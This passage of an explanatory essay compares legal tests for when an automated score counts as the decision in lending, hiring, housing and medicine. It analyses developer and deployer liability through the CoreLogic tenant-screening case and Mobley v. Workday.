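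Colorado's 2024 AI Act set a much broader test. It covered AI that is a "substantial factor" in a consequential decision, meaning that the output helps to make the decision and can alter the outcome. Such a score would qualify even if the loan officer read every file carefully, so the 2024 wording would cover the second bank as well as the first. The legislature has since amended the act and pushed back its original starting date of February 2026.

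The third test comes from medicine, where the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some software as medical devices. In 2016 Congress exempted certain software that advises health professionals, as long as the professionals can "independently review the basis" for its recommendations and are not meant to rely primarily on them. Software that analyses medical images doesn't qualify. If a similar rule applied to lending, a score with secret weights like SCHUFA's wouldn't qualify either, because the loan officer couldn't see what the score was based on.

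In its 2022 guidance, the FDA expected exempt software to offer clinicians several options instead of one answer. The agency relaxed this in January 2026, and it no longer intends to enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. This is sensible when there is only one reasonable treatment, since listing bad alternatives would not help. But a clinician who sees a single answer has nothing on the screen to compare it with, so more depends on whether she reads the explanation.

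The FDA's test concerns what the product allows a clinician to do, so the developer can meet it before any hospital installs the software. A hospital can later tell its staff to follow every recommendation, even though the explanation still appears on the screen.

For American lenders, an older rule matters more than any of these. A lender that refuses credit must give the applicant the specific main reasons, or tell them how to get the reasons, and it is not enough to say that they failed to reach a qualifying score. All 196 refused applicants have this right whether or not the loan officer read their files, so the bank cannot avoid this duty by claiming that she did.

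### Complying on paper

Suppose the bank wants to keep its cut-off and its 20-second reviews but make the score look advisory. How well this works depends on the legal test for whether the score counts as the decision.

| Test | What matters | What the bank or agency might produce | Would it work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCHUFA | The score's influence on refusals | A contract clause about other factors | Not if someone counts the refusals |
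| UK Article 22A | Quality of review in each case | A review policy and a typed reason in each file | Until someone checks how the officer works |
| AI Act classification | Type of system | A claim that the score is only preparatory | No, because the score is a profile |
| AI Act oversight | Whether people can override the system | A warning, a training course and an override button | Probably, for much of the duty |
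| California | Reviewer's knowledge, analysis and authority | A training certificate and a job description | For knowledge and authority, but not for analysis |
| Colorado (2024 wording) | Whether the score can alter the outcome | A claim that the officer decides | No, if the score could tip the balance |
| FDA | Whether a clinician can review the basis | An explanation that nobody opens | Yes, if the explanation is adequate |

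The tests of influence are hard to satisfy with documents alone because the evidence is in the bank's results. They are also the hardest tests for an honest agency to apply in advance. A test based on the type of system avoids both problems, but it treats the careful second bank's score the same as the first bank's.

Tests of review quality come closest to measuring what matters to the applicant, which is whether anyone considered her case. But it is tempting for a lender to fake careful review, because spending five minutes on each of 200 files would take the loan officer nearly 17 hours, while spending 20 seconds on each would take just over an hour. The lender could add a menu of standard reasons to the software in an afternoon, and every file would then contain an explanation, whether or not the officer had read it.

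Regulators can look beyond such records because data protection law requires the deployer to be able to demonstrate that it complies. The employers the ICO spoke to had managers select candidates by hand, but could not consistently show how they kept those managers from relying too heavily on the scores when there were many applications. A bank in the same position would need better evidence than a policy, such as figures on how often its officer overrides the score just below the cut-off or how many planted errors she catches.

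## Who is responsible when a threshold does harm?

When someone loses a home or a job because of a badly chosen threshold, at least two organisations are usually involved, the one that built the software and the one that configured it. Two US cases suggest different limits on the builder's liability. In one, an appeals court ruled that a tenant-screening company had not caused a landlord's refusal. In the other, which is ongoing, a judge has let job applicants sue the company that supplied the screening software.

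### A shoplifting charge in Connecticut

Mikhail Arroyo had an accident in July 2015 that left him unable to walk or talk. The following April he was well enough to leave his nursing home, and his mother, Carmen, asked to move to a larger flat in her building so he could live with her. WinnResidential, which managed the building, checked his background with CrimSAFE, a screening product from CoreLogic. CrimSAFE returned "Record(s) Found", and the property manager refused him that day.

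The record was a pending shoplifting charge in Pennsylvania from about a year before the accident. The property manager could not see this on her screen, and Carmen Arroyo did not learn of it until December. Pennsylvania dropped the charge in April 2017. WinnResidential accepted her son in June, ten days after a hearing before Connecticut's human rights commission. WinnResidential and the building later paid $50,000 to settle.

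*Connecticut Fair Housing Ctr et al v. CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions, LLC* (2023), the trial judgment from the US District Court for the District of Connecticut, describes the settings. A landlord filled in a grid with 36 rows for types of offence and four columns for felony convictions, felony charges, other convictions and other charges. In each of the 144 boxes, it set a threshold for the age of a record by entering the number of years for which it wanted to decline applicants with that record. If WinnResidential had entered 0 for minor theft charges, CrimSAFE would presumably have passed Arroyo.

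CrimSAFE showed users the full record by default. WinnResidential had switched this off for staff at its buildings because it feared their leasing commissions would influence them. As a result, only senior managers could see what a record was about.

The timing makes the refusal harder to excuse. On 4 April 2016, the federal housing department warned landlords that an arrest doesn't prove a crime and that they could not justify a policy of excluding people for arrests alone. CoreLogic emailed its customers about the warning on 15 April, and a WinnResidential vice president replied the next day that she would discuss it with the company's lawyers. The property manager refused Arroyo ten days later.

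### Why the screening company won

Carmen Arroyo sued CoreLogic under the Fair Housing Act, which makes it illegal to deny or "otherwise make unavailable" a home because of race or national origin. She argued that refusals based on criminal records disproportionately excluded Hispanic applicants. This kind of claim, called *disparate impact*, doesn't require proof that anyone meant to discriminate.

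In February 2026, the US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit ruled for CoreLogic in *Connecticut Fair Housing Center v. CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions, LLC*. The judges accepted that the act can apply to companies that don't let housing themselves. But Arroyo also had to show that CoreLogic was the *proximate cause* of the refusal, meaning that the refusal followed directly from what the company did. The judges found that too many of WinnResidential's own choices came between CoreLogic's actions and the refusal. WinnResidential had decided which records mattered, who could see them and whether to refuse the application. The screening report also included a request that staff verify the records and follow their own policies.

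Arroyo argued that it was enough that CrimSAFE made housing harder to get and that CoreLogic could foresee this. The judges replied that many things make housing harder to get, and that foreseeability alone doesn't establish proximate cause. She also said CoreLogic could have prevented the refusal by leaving out old records and charges that had not led to a conviction. Federal law lets screening companies report charges for seven years, and the judges would not hold CoreLogic liable for not withholding information it could lawfully supply. They also rejected her argument that CoreLogic had hidden the details from site staff, because WinnResidential had changed the default.

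For her last argument, she borrowed the "cat's paw" rule from employment law. Under that rule, a company can be liable if an unbiased manager fires a worker because of a biased supervisor's false complaints. The judges said the rule applies when the decision-maker is a mere conduit for someone else, and WinnResidential had applied its own criteria.

In its answer to the human rights commission, WinnResidential said that it did not know the facts behind the criminal records, but that it hired a company to do the checks and would "trust in the results". Its executives could have opened the full record at any time. The company's regional manager later testified that he believed CrimSAFE decided who qualified. The trial judge didn't find him credible, partly because he remembered little and a more senior colleague contradicted him.

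CoreLogic had given customers some reason to think it was selling decisions, though. In August 2015, eight months before the refusal, it advertised that CrimSAFE delivered "an accept/decline leasing decision" to staff. The trial judge discounted such wording because newer material emphasised the filter and because Arroyo's own report did not say "decline". Those reasons are fair, but a property manager who sees "Record(s) Found" without seeing the record itself can do little except decline.

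The US Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae* had urged the appeal judges to send the case back for a fuller look at causation. It pointed out that landlords could choose only from the options CoreLogic gave them. An earlier ruling in the same case had noted that CrimSAFE put some traffic accidents in the same category as vandalism, so a landlord could not exclude vandals without also excluding those drivers. CoreLogic therefore wrote part of the rule, though not the part that excluded Arroyo.

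### Software that takes part in the decision

Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through hiring software that Workday supplies to employers, and that every employer rejected him. He applied for one job at 12:55 a.m. and received the rejection at 1:50 a.m. In 2023 he sued Workday but none of the employers.

US discrimination law applies to employers and to "any agent" of an employer. In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (2024), Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that Workday could be such an agent. According to Mobley's complaint, Workday's software recommended some candidates and rejected others, rather than applying employers' criteria "in a rote way." By contrast, Lin reasoned, a company that makes a spreadsheet program doesn't take part in choosing whom to hire when an employer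 uses it to sort applicants by birthdate and hide everyone over forty.

She was also concerned that nobody might be liable. She asked Workday's lawyers about a hypothetical supplier whose tool secretly screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college. The employers wouldn't know, so they wouldn't have discriminated intentionally. If the supplier were exempt, the applicants would have nobody to sue for intentional discrimination.

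At that stage Lin had to assume Mobley's factual claims were true. She dismissed his claim that Workday discriminated on purpose. No court has yet decided whether the software rejected anyone unlawfully, or even whether it scored most of the people suing.

In May 2025 Lin let the age claim go forward on behalf of other applicants. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) calls the standard for this a low bar. More than 15,000 people have since joined. Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reports that in July 2026 Workday failed to get permission for an early appeal on whether job applicants can bring disparate-impact claims under federal age law.

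According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday asked Lin on 10 November to stop applicants from suing as a group. Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge" and says each customer switches on and configures the features. It also argues that applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that used those features and nearly 500 that didn't. Most applications for any job end in rejection or silence, so this argument is weaker than it sounds. A better test would compare the rates of those outcomes between the two groups of employers, and by age, but the data the applicants obtained doesn't include ages. Lin will hear both sides on 9 March 2027.

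### Who wrote the rule?

The rulings conflict less than they first appear to. They concern different laws, and one followed a full trial while the other decided only whether a complaint could proceed. CrimSAFE also resembles Lin's spreadsheet, since it searched for the records the landlord had specified, whereas Workday's software allegedly made its own assessment of who was a good candidate.

Neither ruling settles the supermarket's case, in which the developer's model produced the score of 55 and the chain chose the cut-off of 60. The applicant was rejected because of both. If the model marked her down unfairly for a gap in her work history, the developer contributed to the harm in a way that the chain's cut-off can't explain. If the score was a reasonable rough guide but the chain used it to reject everyone below 60, the chain's choice caused most of the harm.

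The rulings also suggest that a customer's power to configure and override software could count for or against the vendor. WinnResidential's power to do this with CrimSAFE helped to clear CoreLogic. But an agent acts under another's control, so an employer's same power over Workday's software could help to show that Workday is its agent. Chang makes this argument in *Algorithm as Agent* (2026). He says the right to control is enough, even if employers seldom use it and can't inspect the software's reasoning. He would distinguish software that participates in a decision from a mere tool by how much weight it carries in that decision.

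This test has the same drawback as the EU's SCHUFA ruling. The customer determines how much weight a score carries, so a developer could become liable because a recruiter stopped reading applicants' files.

### Does a careful developer take on more risk?

The CoreLogic ruling seems to reward a developer for leaving every choice to its customers. CoreLogic's staff showed landlords what other customers had chosen but said they were not recommending anything, and the trial judge counted this in the company's favour. Advising landlords against using arrests would have been more helpful, but on this reasoning it would also have made the company more involved in the decision.

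Configurability can also protect a developer by making it harder for people to sue as a group. Workday argues that its customers' settings differ so much that a court would have to examine its role job by job. If Judge Lin agrees, thousands of people with small claims would have to sue separately, and most probably wouldn't.

Whether a limit adds to the developer's risk depends on what it limits. The table applies the two cases' reasoning to some common designs. No court has ruled on most of these designs, so the entries are predictions.

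| What the developer does | Likely effect on its liability |
|---|---|
| Applies rules that the customer wrote | Low, as with CrimSAFE |
| Supplies its own score and lets the customer choose a cut-off | Uncertain |
| Presets a cut-off below which the software rejects people | Higher, because the developer wrote the rule |
| Blocks automatic rejections | Probably lower, because the score carries less weight |

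A developer that blocks automatic rejections therefore faces little risk from either ruling. A developer that picks a well-tested cut-off for its customers faces more. Suppose employers that choose their own cut-offs wrongly reject 10,000 people a year, and a cut-off tested by the developer would reduce this to 4,000. If one in 100 of those 4,000 people each won $50,000 from the developer, it would pay $2 million a year even though its cut-off had prevented 6,000 wrongful rejections, whereas it would pay nothing if it left the choice to employers.

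A court could reduce this problem by asking whether the developer's cut-off did more harm than the likely alternative. But that would be little comfort to someone excluded by the new cut-off who would have passed the old one. It seems better to protect a developer from liability if it can show how it tested the cut-off, and to hold it liable if it did not test or ignored the results.

The law on evidence can also discourage useful testing. In *Mobley*, a magistrate judge ruled in May 2026 that Workday need not hand over its bias tests, because its lawyers had selected the data and the tests were for legal advice, not business use. Maatman, Brown and Underwood recommend in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that other companies run their tests under lawyers' direction for the same reason. Companies may be more willing to test if the results can't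 easily be used against them. But a test that a company must keep apart from its business is of little use to the engineers who choose the defaults or to a customer choosing a cut-off.

Maatman and colleagues also report a June 2026 ruling that limits how far a developer can rely on its customers' role as a defense. Lin held that Workday's liability under California's employment law does not depend on its customers' liability, because an agent is directly responsible for what it does on an employer's behalf.

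### When the harm is an injury

The EU has separate rules for physical harm. Its Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, is due to apply to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, so an injured person must show that the software was defective and caused the injury, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damaged property and lost personal data. It does not cover discrimination or purely financial loss, so it would not have helped Arroyo or Mobley. It could help a patient whose sepsis went untreated because the hospital's software had a badly chosen default threshold.

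Such a patient would be in a stronger position than Arroyo. Courts must consider a product's reasonably foreseeable use when deciding whether it is defective, and it is foreseeable that hospitals will leave defaults alone. Also, if the software was defective, the manufacturer can't reduce what it owes the patient by showing that the hospital made mistakes. It would have to recover a share from the hospital afterwards. If the software was sound and the hospital set a reckless threshold, the manufacturer would probably owe nothing.

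### Control, foresight, profit and prevention

Legal liability is only part of the question, because a company can win in court and still have acted badly. Someone can be held morally responsible on several grounds.

One basis for responsibility is control. If people are responsible only for what they control, and the deployer controls the threshold, then the deployer is responsible. This fits WinnResidential's grid fairly well, but the developer controls which options exist, as the category that mixed vandals with drivers shows. Responsibility should also depend on the power to control a threshold, whether or not anyone uses it. Otherwise a hospital that never looked at its sepsis threshold would escape responsibility, even though a patient's family would complain about exactly that neglect.

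The case for holding the developer responsible is stronger if responsibility depends on who could foresee the harm. Lenders have used a credit score of 620 as a cut-off for thirty years, so any company that sells a score can foresee that some customers will use it the same way. But Workday has more than 11,500 customers, and it can foresee that some will misuse a feature without knowing which ones. Foreseeing misuse in general can't be enough to make a developer responsible, because companies that sell spreadsheets can foresee that too.

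The argument for holding the developer responsible is much stronger when it knows about a particular customer. CoreLogic met WinnResidential's executives every quarter to review the screening results. According to the summary of a January 2019 meeting, WinnResidential could "possibly increase" its settings if it was having trouble with crime. A developer that works closely enough with a customer to suggest stricter settings can also ask who reads the records.

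It seems fair that those who profit from a practice should help compensate the people it harms, but profiting doesn't show that they did anything wrong. Both companies gained here. CoreLogic charged more for CrimSAFE than for CrimCHECK, its unfiltered product, and the filter's selling point was that it saved staff the work of interpreting records, which nobody did for Arroyo. But many applicants gained as well. CrimCHECK reported a record for 14% of applicants and CrimSAFE for only 6% of the same people, so the filter kept landlords from seeing an old or minor offence for 80 in every 1,000 applicants.

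Being able to prevent harm is probably the best basis for a duty to do so, provided that prevention is easy and doesn't create a worse problem. CoreLogic could have removed minor charges from the grid for every landlord at once, while Carmen Arroyo needed more than a year to change the outcome for one person. The objection is that a landlord who wanted those records could have bought CrimCHECK and seen everything. Setting minor charges to 0 until a landlord chose otherwise would have risked much less. It would also have avoided a hazard CoreLogic described in its own training slides, that boxes left unconfigured would lead to "high declines".

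### Many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson named the *problem of many hands* in 1980. He observed that it is hard to say who is morally responsible for the outcome of a government's decisions because so many officials contribute to them. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computing in 1996, adding that people readily blame the computer and that software companies claim ownership of their products while refusing liability for them.

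When Carmen Arroyo sought an explanation for the refusal, the property manager gave her CoreLogic's phone number. In its standard refusal letter, which never reached her, WinnResidential also referred applicants to CoreLogic, but stated that CoreLogic had not made the decision and could not give specific reasons for it. When she asked CoreLogic for the file, its staff at first wanted a power of attorney, which her son was no longer capable of granting. They later agreed to accept proof that a court had put her in charge of his affairs, but her copies lacked a visible seal. WinnResidential told the human rights commission that it relied on CoreLogic.

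The applicants suing Workday have similar trouble getting evidence. Some of Workday's customers told them to ask Workday for the customers' applicant data, but the magistrate judge later refused to make Workday hand it over because Workday has no right to demand it from the customers.

Even when many people contribute to a harm, individual officials can still answer for their part, as Thompson himself argued. One person's responsibility doesn't shrink because others share it. If two managers both see that a setting is excluding people unlawfully and both leave it alone, each is as much to blame as if the other did not exist. In Arroyo's case, the choices were not very hard to trace once the trial had produced the documents. Much of what looks like a problem of many hands is a lack of records, which a log of who changed each threshold would partly solve.

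### The person nearest the harm

When many people contribute to a harmful decision, the last person to handle the case often gets the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this person a *moral crumple zone*, after the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that the human operator of an automated system may absorb the blame despite having had little control, protecting the technology and the company behind it. Her examples include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447.

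The property manager in Windham was in a similar position. Both courts noted that WinnResidential's staff had not followed CoreLogic's instruction to verify the records, but she could not verify a record that her employer had hidden from her. Such an instruction protects the company that issues it even if no one can carry it out, which is a reason to give it little weight unless the reviewer can open the file.

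However, this idea can be used to excuse too much, because an operator in a bad position may still make her own mistakes. The property manager is at most a partial example of Elish's point. She could have asked a senior manager to look at the record before she refused the application. The building's rules also required staff to notify every refused applicant in writing, but Carmen Arroyo got a phone number on a sticky note. WinnResidential and the building paid the settlement, so the property manager did not bear the cost.

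If a reviewer who clears hundreds of cases a day misses most of the errors, her manager can point to her name in the log to show that she approved every one. It is fairest to judge her by what she could have found out in the time she had. If she had too little time to read the files, the person who set the workload should answer for most of what she missed.

### Dividing the duties

One workable way to divide responsibility is to give each party the duties it is best placed to carry out. The person who sets a threshold should count as a separate party from the deployer, because a named individual is more likely than an organisation to write down a reason for the threshold.

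| Who | Duty | The Arroyo case |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Offer sensible categories and defaults, warn customers of known risks, and advertise the product accurately | Warned customers and showed full records by default, but mixed unlike offences and advertised decisions |
| Deployer | Make sure someone with time and the full file judges each case that needs judgment, and answer to the applicant | Hid the file from site staff without having anyone else read it first |
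| Person who set the threshold | Record the reason and the expected errors, and look again when the law or the facts change | Let a minor charge count without a conviction |
| Reviewer | Judge what the file shows, and pass on any case that she can't judge | Refused without asking a senior manager |

Under this division, WinnResidential bears most of the responsibility. Its worry about commissions made it reasonable to keep the decision away from site staff, but someone else then had to make it. In 2018 CrimSAFE flagged 762 of WinnResidential's applicants across the country, about three per working day. At ten minutes per applicant, reading all of their records would have taken one person only about three and a half weeks that year.

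The person who filled in the grid has a partial excuse, because the refusal came only 22 days after the housing department's warning, and a company with more than 120,000 homes might reasonably need longer to revise its policy. That does not excuse the next 14 months, during which Carmen Arroyo kept asking and managers up to vice president knew about the case.

Under this division of responsibility, CoreLogic is less to blame than Arroyo's lawyers argued, but more than the appeal ruling might suggest. It did more than many developers do, and the landlord ignored its most useful advice. But it also had duties that the court did not impose, such as setting a cautious default for charges that had not led to a conviction. That default might have brought Mikhail Arroyo home a year earlier, unless WinnResidential had deliberately changed it.

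Companies can try to contract out of such a scheme. WinnResidential's agreement with CoreLogic made the landlord solely responsible for using the reports lawfully. A clause like this can settle which company pays the other, but it doesn't let a landlord split a category that only CoreLogic can change. Small deployers, such as a landlord with six flats, also have no way to test a screening score, so the developer should do more of the testing and leave fewer thresholds for them to set.

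Dividing the duties could also make the problem of many hands worse, because each party could say that its part was small. The applicant therefore needs one party that must answer to her. This should normally be the deployer, because it chose to use the software and she already has to deal with it. The judge in the humanities grants case took much the same view when she treated ChatGPT's labels as the government's own. If the fault lay in the developer's score, the deployer can recover the money from the developer. If the deployer cannot pay, or could not have known that the score was biased, the applicant should be able to go directly to the developer. Lin tried to close this gap in the Workday ruling.
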